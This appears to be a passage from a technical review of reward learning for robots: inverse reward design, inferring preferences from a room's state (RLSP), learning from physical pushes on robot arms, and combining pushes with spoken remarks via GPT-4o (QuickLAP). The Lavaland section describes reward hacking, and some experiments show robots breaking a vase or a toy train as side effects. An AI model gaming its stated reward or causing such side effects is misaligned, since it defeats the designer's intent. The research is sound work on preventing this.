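The result of worst-case planning depends on how the engineers encoded the features. Suppose they had counted steps spent off the lava instead of on it. In training this count is ten for every run, so Alice's reward again does not determine its weight. With the same three possible weights, the worst-case scores are −96 for the straight route and −110 for the detour, so the robot drives through the lava. Measuring features relative to a reference point fixes this. If the reference is the training total of ten, the straight route has a count of −1 and the detour 0, and the worst-case scores return to −16 and −10.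 The researchers compared three kinds of reference point and found that training totals worked best, probably because their test maps resembled the training map.

They also let the robot assume a different worst case at each step. This is more cautious than using one worst case throughout, but it was much more robust because the robot has only a limited sample of weight vectors. With one worst case throughout, a single vector in that sample would have to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once.

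### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland and measured how often the robot's route touched lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava.

In the simplest condition, the robot had one feature for each terrain, including lava. Another condition tested reward hacking, where a robot scores well on the stated reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. Suppose a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. Alice could put these weights on either sensor and get the same behaviour there, so the robot can't tell which sensor she meant to rely on. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as a target and the other reads it as grass. A lava cell is therefore worth 1 or −0.2 depending on the sensor. A real target is worth 1 on both, so the cautious robot goes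 there.

In these two conditions, robots using inverse reward design reliably avoided the problems that the literal robots ran into. The harder conditions had no lava indicator. Instead, the robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, with a different distribution for each terrain. When the simulated designer fitted a linear reward directly to these numbers, the results were much the same as before. When the designer instead trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target and put weights on the labels, every method did much worse. A classifier without a label for lava has a fair chance of labelling some of it as target.

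The robot could avoid lava without an indicator because lava still produced unusual numbers, and the training map couldn't rule out weightings of the 50 numbers that would penalise it. If lava had produced the same numbers as dirt, the robot would have had no reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that describing the terrain by its three colour values would probably leave no set of weights close to the true reward. So their method can cope with a feature whose weight Alice forgot, or one hidden in a rich enough set of measurements, but not one that the measurements miss. The experiments don't show whether the model describes the mistakes of real designers, because a program supplied the stated weights in every condition.

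### The cost of caution

A robot that plans for the worst avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. With a worst-case weight of −10, the robot in the example would walk up to nine extra steps to avoid one cell of either lava or gold. The −10 comes from the prior belief the engineers gave the robot, so they have to decide how cautious it should be without knowing what it will encounter.

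The researchers expected the solution to depend mainly on asking the designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the designer's trial and error with a series of questions in which the designer compares reward functions. The robot picks the questions that should be most informative, and this method did substantially better than the original in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats the rewards as joint evidence. This is easier for the designer than finding one reward that works everywhere. But if none of the environments contains lava, the weight on lava still cancels out.

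The more recent *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of plausible stated rewards, each sufficiently correlated with the true one, instead of trying to reconstruct what the designer had in mind. How cautious the policy becomes depends on how much correlation is required.

### A room that people have already arranged

A robot that has never seen lava can only be careful with it, but it can learn how to treat a vase in a living room from the fact that people have been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends to a purple door, forgetting to mention a vase in the middle of the room. The robot sees that the vase is intact, although it stands on the direct path Alice would have taken across the room. This suggests that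 Alice cares about the vase, because otherwise she would probably have broken it by now.

Their method is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. The robot sees only the current state of the room, s₀, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(history | w), with the sum running over all histories that end in s₀

The probability of a history is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of Alice's action and the probability of the state it led to. The Boltzmann model gives the probability of each action based on the total reward Alice can expect from that action onwards. RLSP then uses gradient ascent to find the weights that make the current state most probable. In each round, it calculates how each history would change the weights if it were a demonstration, and averages these changes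 according to how probable each history is given s₀.

Suppose Alice's own goal was to reach a door. The direct path takes four steps and goes through the vase, while two paths around the vase take six steps each. Each step lowers her reward by 1, and β is 1. The robot doesn't know which path she took, so it adds the probabilities of the two detours to find the chance that the vase is still intact.

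| Position of the vase | Chance it is intact if Alice doesn't care | Chance if breaking it costs her 5 |
|---|---|---|
| On the direct path | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Only on a path of 12 steps | 0.9997 | over 0.9999 |

In the first row, the intact vase raises the odds that Alice cares about it by a factor of 4.6. In the second row, it barely changes the odds, because Alice would hardly ever have gone near the vase. We also learn little from a carpet in the middle of the room, since it looks the same whether or not she walked on it.

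Shah and colleagues tried RLSP in small grid worlds with hand-chosen features. In the vase room, the features were the number of broken vases, whether someone was standing on a carpet, and the location of each door. They compared RLSP with a robot that followed only the stated goal and two that also avoided side effects. One was penalised for changing any feature from its starting value, and the other for making states unreachable. The table shows which robots behaved as Alice wanted.

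| Environment | Stated goal only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost states | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on Alice's path | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Breakable toy train running on a track | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples to collect, with no stated goal | no | no | no | yes |
| Toy train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the goal | no | no | no | yes |
| Vase far from Alice's path | no | yes | yes | no |

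The toy train and battery tests show why a general penalty for change is a poor substitute for preferences. The train moves by itself, which changes its location feature, so the robot penalized for every change broke the train to stop it. In the battery test, putting in a battery is a change that Alice wants, but both penalties count it as damage. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice likes a running train, but also that she dislikes batteries. Using up a battery and keeping the train running happened together, so the state of the room gave almost no way to tell which one she wanted.

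RLSP failed only in the room with the far-away vase, which the researchers designed to expose a weakness in the method. The vase wasn't on Alice's route, so the robot inferred a weight near zero for it. The robot then broke the vase because it was on the robot's own route.

In each of these rooms, the researchers left something out of the stated goal but kept a feature for it in the list. If the list had not included the number of broken vases, the robot could not have learned from any history to protect the vases.

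### Where Alice started, and how long ago

So far the robot has known where Alice began. If it treats every starting state as equally likely, it avoids the far-away vase too, because some of the possible histories now begin at the purple door, and Alice's shortest path from there would have gone through the vase. In the ordinary vase room, the same change weakens the evidence because in many of the new histories Alice has no chance to break anything. When the robot knows the starting point, it also mistakenly gives carpets a small positive weight because the few possible paths happen to cross them. This weight almost disappears when the robot considers more paths.

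The robot also has to assume how many steps Alice has taken. If it assumes too few, almost any goal could explain what she did, so the robot learns little. If it assumes too many, the effect depends on which preference it is inferring. A vase still intact after 100 steps is stronger evidence that Alice protects vases than one still intact after ten. But two apples in a basket after 100 steps suggest that she doesn't much like collecting apples, since she could have picked many more. So an overestimate does less harm when the robot is inferring what to avoid than when it is inferring which tasks to do. Shah and colleagues found that with the wrong number of steps, performance fell towards, but not below, that of a robot given only the stated goal, though they warn that this may be specific to their grid worlds.

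A snapshot can mislead in other ways. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, a follow-up paper by Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The paper adds that several people usually share a room, while the model treats its current state as the work of one person. The model would then attribute a compromise between two housemates to one person with unusual preferences.

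More recent work on household robots gives them more than a snapshot. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), the robot receives a vague instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", along with a few recordings of earlier behaviour. It looks for the preference that is most probable given the recordings, the instruction and the current surroundings, and then acts on it. Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, describe how people arrange objects with four hand-chosen measures:

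- how well an item fits the space
- how easy it is to reach if people use it often
- whether it is near items for the same task
- whether it is where people would expect to find it

A planner that used participants' preferences on these measures produced arrangements close to the participants' own. A robot could learn much more from a tidy shelf using a list like this than using a count of broken vases, but the list still limits it to reasons that the researchers thought of.

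### Adding what the room shows to what Alice said

Once RLSP has inferred weights from the room, the robot adds them to the stated ones:

w_final = w_room + λ w_stated

The two parts usually conflict. The current state of the room tends to score highest under the inferred weights, because they come from assuming that Alice wanted it that way. A robot that used only these weights would often do nothing, but Alice gave it a goal because she wanted something to change. λ therefore has to be large enough that the robot moves, but not so large that it walks through the vase.

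Shah and colleagues tuned λ in their experiments. Lindner and colleagues say there is no clear way to set this balance, because it depends on the scales of the two rewards. In their tests, they knew that the stated goal alone would cause bad behaviour, so they increased the influence of the inferred weights until the robot's behaviour changed. The owner of a real robot wouldn't know that the goal was faulty, and so couldn't use this method.

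Shah and colleagues also tried using the stated weights as the centre of the robot's prior belief and adjusting them based on the state of the room. This method assumes that Alice's preferences are probably close to the goal she gave the robot, but they are predictably different, for the reason above. The two methods performed about equally well, though simple addition was perhaps slightly more robust. The researchers suggest splitting the inferred weights into Alice's task, such as going to the black door, and her standing conditions, such as not breaking vases. The robot would then add only the conditions to its own goal, but it would need a way to separate them from the task.

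### When the sources conflict

Adding information from two sources is more doubtful when they contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A robot that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her actions will be equally confident that she prefers cake.

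The usual way to combine evidence is to multiply likelihoods, which works badly when sources conflict. Suppose two sources estimate a weight at +3 and −3, each with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The product is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71, as narrow as if both estimates had been 0. The robot becomes confident in a value that neither source supports, when the disagreement should have made it less sure.

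Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD, which mixes behaviours instead of weights. The robot picks a random proportion, say 30 per cent, and simulates a set of trajectories in which that share follows one source's reward and the rest follow the other's. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this with other proportions gives a spread of rewards, from almost entirely cake to almost entirely toast. They prove that following any reward in the spread is no worse, by Alice's true reward, than following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is modest and doesn't protect a vase that both sources ignore.

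The test used a grid-world kitchen and a planner that avoids destroying options it may need later. One source gave cake a weight of 3, toast 0 and pasta 1, while the other gave cake 0, toast 3 and pasta 1. Cake and toast both start from dough, but pasta needs the flour itself. With MIRD, the robot made dough because neither source on its own would lead it to make pasta. A variant called MIRD-IF takes each weight from either source independently, so one possible combination is cake 0, toast 0 and pasta 1. With this variant, the robot therefore kept the flour.

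Either result can make sense, depending on how the sources go wrong. If one source has all of Alice's weights right, keeping the flour just delays her meal. If each source has a few weights wrong, she might want pasta. A designer has to choose between a robot that acts on what the sources agree about and one that allows for both being wrong.

Multiplying can fail even when the sources agree. In another test, the kitchen already had a cake in it, from which RLSP inferred a cake weight of about 0.1, while the stated weight was 1. Combining the two, assuming normally distributed errors, gave an average of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves about a 22 per cent chance that Alice dislikes cake. The cautious robot therefore didn't make one, while all the other methods did. But MIRD needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning for every reward in its spread, and Krasheninnikov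 and colleagues say this could take too much computation outside toy problems.

Sources that don't conflict may still leave the same ambiguities about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources narrow down the reward more than either does alone if each can resolve an ambiguity that the other can't. But most kinds of data seem to leave similar ambiguities in any one environment.

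### Features that nobody listed

RLSP has to consider every possible state of the room, which is feasible only in small grid worlds, and it needs a hand-chosen feature list. Lindner and colleagues tried to remove both limits with Deep RLSP, which trains neural networks to simulate backwards in time. Given a state, one network predicts the action Alice has just taken, and another predicts the state she was in before it. The robot uses these networks to simulate a past, then simulates forwards from where that past began, using its current estimate of the weights. If the forward runs break the vase and the backward ones don't, it lowers the weight on broken vases.

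The features come from another network, a variational autoencoder, which learns to encode each state as 30 numbers and to reconstruct the state from them. The reward is still a linear function, now of these 30 numbers. The researchers didn't let the network learn its features from the single observed state, because one state contains too little information and the result might be a reward for being in exactly that state and nothing else.

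"Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past" tests Deep RLSP on simulated robots that had to balance, run or hop. The observed states came from policies trained on the true reward, not from people. The paper compares Deep RLSP with a much simpler method that ignores the past and rewards the robot for having features similar to those of the observed states. The table gives average scores over three runs when each method was given a single state.

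| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Copying the observed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The simpler method did better on three of the four tasks, so for running and hopping the simulated past added nothing. A single snapshot of a running body includes its speed, which reveals most of the task. Simulating the past helped more with unusual skills. Given one state of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, while copying the features produced nothing like it. The researchers judged this by watching videos, because their attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive. The rewards Deep RLSP learned for these skills worked well only with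 light training. When the researchers trained a policy on them for longer, the cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

Learned features depend on the data used to train them. Lindner and colleagues usually trained the autoencoder on random movements, but a randomly controlled pendulum falls over almost at once, so they had to add recordings of an expert balancing it. For the vase room and the other grid worlds, they went back to the hand-chosen features, and Deep RLSP then matched the original RLSP. They didn't expect the network to find the right features there, because a door in that world matters only as a place Alice wants to reach, and random movements contain no information about what she wants.

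## Pushing a robot arm

The robot in Alice's room learned from what she had done before it arrived. A person who works beside a robot arm can also push it. Impedance control, the most common way to control such an arm, makes it behave as if springs tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way when somebody pushes it and returns to the path when they let go. If it is carrying coffee over a laptop, the person has to keep pushing until the cup has passed the laptop.

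Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the robot's weights are wrong. Their robot changes the weights while it is still moving and plans a new path for the rest of the task. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe the method more fully and report more experiments.

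### From a push to new weights

A push happens at one moment, but the reward scores whole trajectories. The researchers therefore bend the planned trajectory in the direction of the push:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μ A⁻¹ u

Here ξ_r (xi) is the planned trajectory and u is the person's force, which is zero except at the moment of the push. μ sets how far the path bends, and A⁻¹ spreads the bend smoothly over the neighbouring points while keeping both ends fixed. The bent path, ξ_h, is the robot's guess at the path the person would have preferred. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the choice set is every push the person could have made, and the bent path is the grounding.

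The model assumes that people want a better path but would rather not work for it:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, w) ∝ exp(w · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

Φ is the list of summed features. The last term is the effort penalty, which grows with the distance between the two paths, and λ sets how much the person minds effort. This is the Boltzmann choice model with β fixed at 1. Without the penalty, the model would predict that people push the arm all the way to their ideal path, so a gentle nudge would suggest that they wanted only a slight change. The penalty allows for the possibility that the nudge could also come from someone who wants a big change but doesn't want to push harder.

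Summing over every possible path is too slow for a moving arm, so the researchers replace the sum with the single term for the planned path. They also add a prior belief that the weights are close to their starting values. The best estimate then has a very simple form:

w_new = w_old + α (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The weight of a feature goes up if the bent path has more of that feature than the planned one, and down if it has less. α is the learning rate. The effort penalty has disappeared because, after the shortcut, it no longer interacts with the weights. In the exact model, a given nudge implies a stronger preference the more the person dislikes effort, and engineers now have to account for this when they choose α.

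With the robot arm, the same change in features always moves the weights by the same amount, whereas PIE, in the pizza study, learns less from a repeated signal as its weights come to predict it. The arm stops learning because its new path no longer needs pushing. If nobody touches the arm, the weights don't change, even though a person who watches it and leaves it alone is probably content with how it moves.

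Losey and colleagues tested how much these shortcuts worsened performance in a simulation with one unknown weight. They measured regret, the amount by which the reward falls short of the best possible. A robot that tracked the probability of each possible weight had a normalised regret of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for one that used the shortcuts. In another simulation, they compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that simply adopted the bent path. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The other robot needed more because each push fixed only the nearby part of the path.

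### Is a push a lesson?

Losey and colleagues call pushes intentional and also describe them as implicit communication. Both can be right, because people can push an arm on purpose without meaning to teach it anything. Someone who pushes the arm because it is carrying coffee towards a laptop, and who would push just as hard if it couldn't learn, is giving an implicit signal. The push is explicit if the same person knows that the arm adapts and pushes early so that it will avoid the laptop by itself next time.

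The likelihood above fits the person who just wants the cup out of the way, but a teacher might exaggerate the push to make the point clear. Because a harder push bends the path further, it changes the weights more, and the robot would overestimate how much the teacher cares about the laptop.

Participants in the experiments were closer to teachers, because Losey and colleagues showed ten people the path the arm should follow and asked them to make it do so with as little contact as possible. The arm carried a cup, which people had to keep upright in one task, bring closer to the table in another and steer away from a laptop in the third. The learning arm needed less force and less time in contact than an arm under impedance control, and came closer to the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning arm 5.1 on average for how well it understood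 them, and the arm that didn't learn 1.7. They did not find the learning arm more predictable. One participant said that a hard push sometimes seemed to put the robot into another mode.

Each of these tasks had only one unknown weight, so the robot never had to work out what a push was about.

### A push that changes three things

When several weights are unknown, the robot faces feature coupling, where one action changes several features at once, as in the earlier example of the used-up battery and the running toy train. Coupling is common in robot arms, because a person who pushes an arm with seven joints can hardly move the cup sideways without also lifting or tipping it a little.

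Suppose the arm is carrying coffee across the desk again, and the robot has three features: closeness to the laptop, height above the desk and tilt of the cup. Each is an average over the path, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers keep the weight on path length fixed, so it can be left out here. The robot has the right weights for height and tilt but gives closeness to the laptop no weight. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop, which lowers closeness by 0.4, raises height by 0.2 and raises tilt by 0.1. The learning rate is 1, and three pushes in a row each change the features by these amounts.

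| Feature | Person's weight | Robot's weight at first | After one push | After three pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to laptop | −1.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Height | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Tilt | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |

The laptop weight is now correct, but the learned reward function also rewards carrying the cup high and gives a smaller penalty for tilting it than before. The person will have to push the arm back down, and may tip the cup again while doing so.

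Consistent slips don't cancel out over many pushes, as random ones would tend to. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body at the same time. The robot wrongly learned to come close to the person, who then had to correct it. This did not happen when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

### One feature at a time

Bajcsy and colleagues' remedy, in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), is to assume that each push is about a single feature. In principle, the robot could calculate how changing each weight would change its best path, then pick the weight whose effect looks most like the push, but this is too slow to do during a push. The researchers therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, so the robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates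 only that feature's weight.

In the example, closeness to the laptop changes most. After three pushes its weight is −1.2, and the other two weights are still correct. The person can teach the robot about height with a later push. In the simulation with the biased person, this rule cut the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

Losey and colleagues tested the rule in a user study with twelve people, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. The robot's features were path length, distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In one task, only the weight on table distance was wrong, while in the other the weight on cup angle was wrong too. Each participant did both tasks with both versions of the robot, and the researchers told them how each version learned.

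When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave final weights significantly closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001). When only the table weight was wrong, this method did better on the cup's angle, which the robot had right from the beginning, but significantly worse on the distance from the table (p < 0.001), the only feature people were trying to correct. This is probably because some pushes towards the table turned the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot left the table weight unchanged.

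Across both tasks, the one-feature robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction (p < 0.0001 for each weight), and participants noticed that they had less to undo (p < 0.01). But they pushed for about as long and as hard with both versions, and the researchers found no overall difference in how far the arm's actual paths fell short of the ideal. Having fewer wrong updates should matter more on later runs than it did in the study.

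The rule can also pick the wrong feature. Suppose a clumsy push lowers closeness to the laptop by 0.4 but adds 0.5 to the tilt. The robot updates only the tilt weight, from −1 to −0.5, and learns nothing about the laptop. Updating every weight would at least have moved the laptop weight in the right direction. Even with a careful push, the outcome depends on how the engineers scaled the features. If 1 on the tilt scale means 90 degrees, the original change of 0.1 is 9 degrees. If 1 meant 20 degrees, the same 9 degrees would count as 0.45 and exceed the 0.4 for the laptop. On that scale the tilt weight starts at −0.22, so a single push would raise it to +0.23, and the robot would act as if the person liked a tilted cup. Losey and colleagues normalise their features to equal sensitivity for this reason, but this is harder with thirty features than with three intuitive ones.

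The rule also can't make two changes from one push, because it discards one of them. A person who wants both can push once for each or, if the system also accepts speech, say what they want changed.

Both update rules treat each push as separate evidence. If somebody pushes the arm sideways and then down to correct the height, the two pushes together show that the person intended only the sideways movement, but the downward push alone looks like a new preference. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead presents a method that learns from connected pushes as a sequence.

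### Pushes that no listed feature explains

The one-feature rule doesn't help if the relevant feature isn't on the list. If the robot in the example has no laptop feature, the same push changes only two measured features, height and tilt, and height changes more. After three pushes, the learned reward favours carrying the cup high, but the robot still carries it over the laptop.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot estimate β afresh for every push, whereas other systems fix it in advance or measure it in a practice session. The robot treats a low value as a sign that the push was about something missing from its list of features.

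The estimate rests on wasted effort. The robot first calculates how the push changed its listed features. It then searches for the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed them in the same way. Somebody who cared only about the listed features would have had no reason to push harder than that. The estimate is:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and people can push down or sideways, so k is 2. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a squared force of 25. Pushing straight down with 3 units would have had the same effect on height, with a squared force of 9. That gives a β of 2/32, or about 0.06, so the push was probably about something other than height. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways gives a β of 4, which is what we would expect from somebody who wanted the cup lower and has a normal human arm.

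If that same person pushes twice as hard in exactly the same direction, β falls from 4 to 1, because the wasted effort grows with the square of the force. The formula therefore has the odd effect of making the robot treat a push as less reliable when the person is more insistent.

The robot converts β into a probability p that its listed features explain the push. For this it uses earlier pushes for which the researchers knew the answer, and it also takes into account how the features changed. It then scales the update:

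w_new = w_old + α p (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

At p = 1 this is the original rule, and at p = 0 the robot learns nothing. If p is 0.1 for each push away from the unlisted laptop, three pushes still wrongly raise the height weight, but only from −0.5 to −0.44 instead of to +0.1.

### Taking features off the list

To test the estimate, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to push a moving arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during these sessions. The researchers later estimated β from the recorded pushes, using feature lists that either included or left out the feature the person meant to change. The estimates were significantly higher when the list included that feature (p = 0.0017) and mostly close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to change a missing feature still changed the listed ones by a fair amount, so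 a robot with a fixed β would have learned from them.

Twelve other people then worked with an arm that learned as it moved. In each of four tasks, the arm carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and the feature they had to correct was either on the arm's list or missing from it. Each person did all four tasks with a fixed β and with an estimated one, without knowing how either version worked. They saw the wrong path and the right one before each task.

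| Measure | Feature on the list | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the actual path from the ideal, in features | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How much the weights moved around during learning | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) | less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot without the right feature can't learn what they want, whatever its β, and estimating β can only help it avoid making things worse.

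The study is good evidence that the method limits the damage from a missing feature, at least in conditions that suited it. The robot's estimate of what an unexplained push looks like came from people pushing the same model of arm to change some of the same features. Bobu and colleagues say that without this calibration the settings can profoundly affect how well the method works, and that they cannot yet calibrate it automatically. In a home, nobody would be there to label the pushes. The results for listed features are also weaker than they look, because failing to find a difference among twelve people doesn't show that estimating β does no harm.

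### Confident and wrong

The same idea works for demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had twelve people move a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. There was time for a fuller calculation, so the robot considered 19 weight vectors together with nine values of β. Each weight vector had length 1, which fixed the scale of β.

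When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot learned the right weights with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which was not on the list, no set of weights stood out and β was low. These first results were what the researchers had hoped for.

When the researchers changed the starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their body also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The robot's features didn't include distance from the body, but feature coupling hid this omission because distance from the laptop, which was included, explained the same behaviour. In the other demonstrations from that position, people ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was lower when it used all twelve demonstrations together.

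β can also be low when nothing is missing. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best possible demonstration plunges straight down and then skims along the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as anybody would with coffee in it. Individually, their demonstrations looked careless to the robot, although all twelve together led it to the right weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a gap in the feature list from a mistake in the Boltzmann model of how people choose.

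They think the biggest limitation is that a robot may use the features it has to explain, tolerably well, behaviour that is really about something else. Adding features makes the robot less likely to lack the one that matters. But if that one is still missing, some combination of the others is more likely to fit the behaviour, and the robot will need more varied evidence to notice the gap.

How the robot should respond to a low β is a separate decision. The 2020 paper suggests that a robot sharing a task with somebody could stop and ask what they meant, while one doing a task near somebody could ignore the push and carry on. Ignoring the push protects the weights from a bad update but leaves the laptop at risk. The arm gives way while the person is pushing, but when they let go it returns to a path that carries the coffee over the keyboard, as it would have under impedance control.

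Bobu and colleagues' robot learns less from a push that its listed features can't explain, but it doesn't identify the missing feature. Ideally, they write, it would do so and add the feature to the list. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid the list by learning a reward model from scratch, without assumptions about the task. But many such models would fit a single push, so other researchers have kept the list and had people teach the robot the missing feature with short, separate movements of the arm.

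## Correcting and speaking at the same time

People who push a robot can also say why they are doing it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses what a person says to interpret the push. In most of its experiments, a partly self-driving car comes too close to a traffic cone and the driver turns the wheel. That turn could mean that the driver wants to avoid cones, change lanes or stay close to puddles. Saying "Stay away from the cones!" makes the purpose clear but doesn't specify how far away the car should stay.

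The car has a linear reward with six hand-chosen features, scaled so that 1 is the best value and bad situations score close to 0:

- how close the car is to the desired speed
- how well it stays centred in its lane
- whether it stays on the road
- its distance from cones
- its distance from other cars
- its distance from puddles

As with the robot arm, the researchers calculate how the correction changed each feature over the planned path. Adding those changes directly to the weights would cause the feature coupling problem again, because turning away from the cone also moves the car off the centre of its lane.

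### From a remark to numbers

Abi Nader and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, without any extra training, to convert the remark into numbers in two steps. GPT-4o is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies. The first prompt contains the remark, the six features, the amount by which the correction changed each one, and a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if it changed a lot. GPT-4o replies with a 1 for each feature that the remark concerns and a 0 for each of the others. The features are therefore selected based on the remark, whereas under the one-feature rule for robot arms, a clumsy push could select the wrong feature.

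The second prompt has GPT-4o estimate how much each weight should change and rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. If the driver says "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, GPT-4o may mark both features in its first reply, and should then propose small changes with moderate confidence in its second. If the driver says "Stay away from the cones", it should mark only the cone feature and propose a large change with high confidence.

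*Masked IRL* (2025) also uses a language model to mark what is relevant to an instruction, but combines the marks with demonstrations instead of pushes.

### Combining the push and the remark

QuickLAP multiplies three probabilities, following Bayes' rule. The first is a Gaussian prior, a bell curve for each weight centred on its current value. The curve's precision, Λ, is 1 divided by its variance, so a weight with high precision is hard to move. In the experiments, the precision was about 1 for features marked 1 and a million for features marked 0.

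The second is the Boltzmann probability of the correction, as in the work on robot arms. The third should be the probability of the remark given the person's weights, but calculating it would require a model of how people choose their words. The researchers instead treat the change proposed by GPT-4o, written here as δ (delta), as a noisy measurement of the gap between the person's weight and the car's:

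δ ~ Normal(w − w_old, σ²)

The variance σ² comes from the confidence m. With the scale set to 1, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Abi Nader and colleagues calculate it as:

σ² = ((1 − m) / m)²

A confidence of 0.25 gives a variance of 9, and a confidence of 0.75 gives 1/9. Taking logarithms turns the product of the three probabilities into a sum. Apart from constants, the sum for each feature is:

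w ΔΦ − Λ(w − w_old)² / 2 − (δ − (w − w_old))² / (2σ²)

ΔΦ is the change that the correction made in the feature. The most probable weight is where the slope of this expression is zero, which gives the update:

w_new = w_old + (σ² ΔΦ + δ) / (Λσ² + 1)

With Λ at 1 and a variance of 9, which represents a vague remark, the car changes the weight by 0.9 of the change implied by the push plus 0.1 of the change implied by the remark. A more specific remark, with a variance of 1/9, reverses these shares.

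Suppose the driver's turn raises the cone feature by 0.4, lowers the puddle feature by 0.2 because the car is now nearer a puddle, and lowers the lane feature by 0.3. For "Stay away!", GPT-4o marks cones and puddles and proposes +1 for each, with a confidence of 0.25. For "Stay away from the cones", it marks only cones and proposes +2, with a confidence of 0.75.

| Weight | Change from the push alone | With "Stay away!" | With "Stay away from the cones" |
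|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from cones | +0.40 | +0.46 | +1.84 |
| Distance from puddles | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Centred in lane | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Even the vague remark protects the lane weight and reduces what the car wrongly learns about puddles by more than half. The specific remark also makes the car learn about cones more than four times as fast, but nearly all of that speedup comes from a number GPT-4o made up.

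To limit the damage from a bad number, the researchers cap the spoken change at five times the physical change in the same feature, so a remark can't affect a feature that the correction didn't change. If a driver steers round the cone and adds "and slow down", the car learns nothing about speed unless the correction also changed its speed.

The formula treats the push and the proposed change as separate evidence, but GPT-4o proposes the change using information about what the push did. If a clumsy turn takes the car away from a puddle and the driver says "Careful!", GPT-4o may interpret the remark as being about the puddle. The formula then counts the push and the proposal as two sources that agree, even though the proposal was based on the push.

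### Simulated drivers

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP with a simulated driver who corrected the car up to four times when it came too close to a cone. The driver also made one of six remarks, from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone." The researchers compared the learned weights with the driver's true weights, ignoring overall scale, and an error of 0 meant a perfect match. One of the other methods used the marks from the first prompt to decide which weights the push could change, but ignored the proposed changes.

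| Scene | Push alone | Push and marks | QuickLAP | Reduction from push alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
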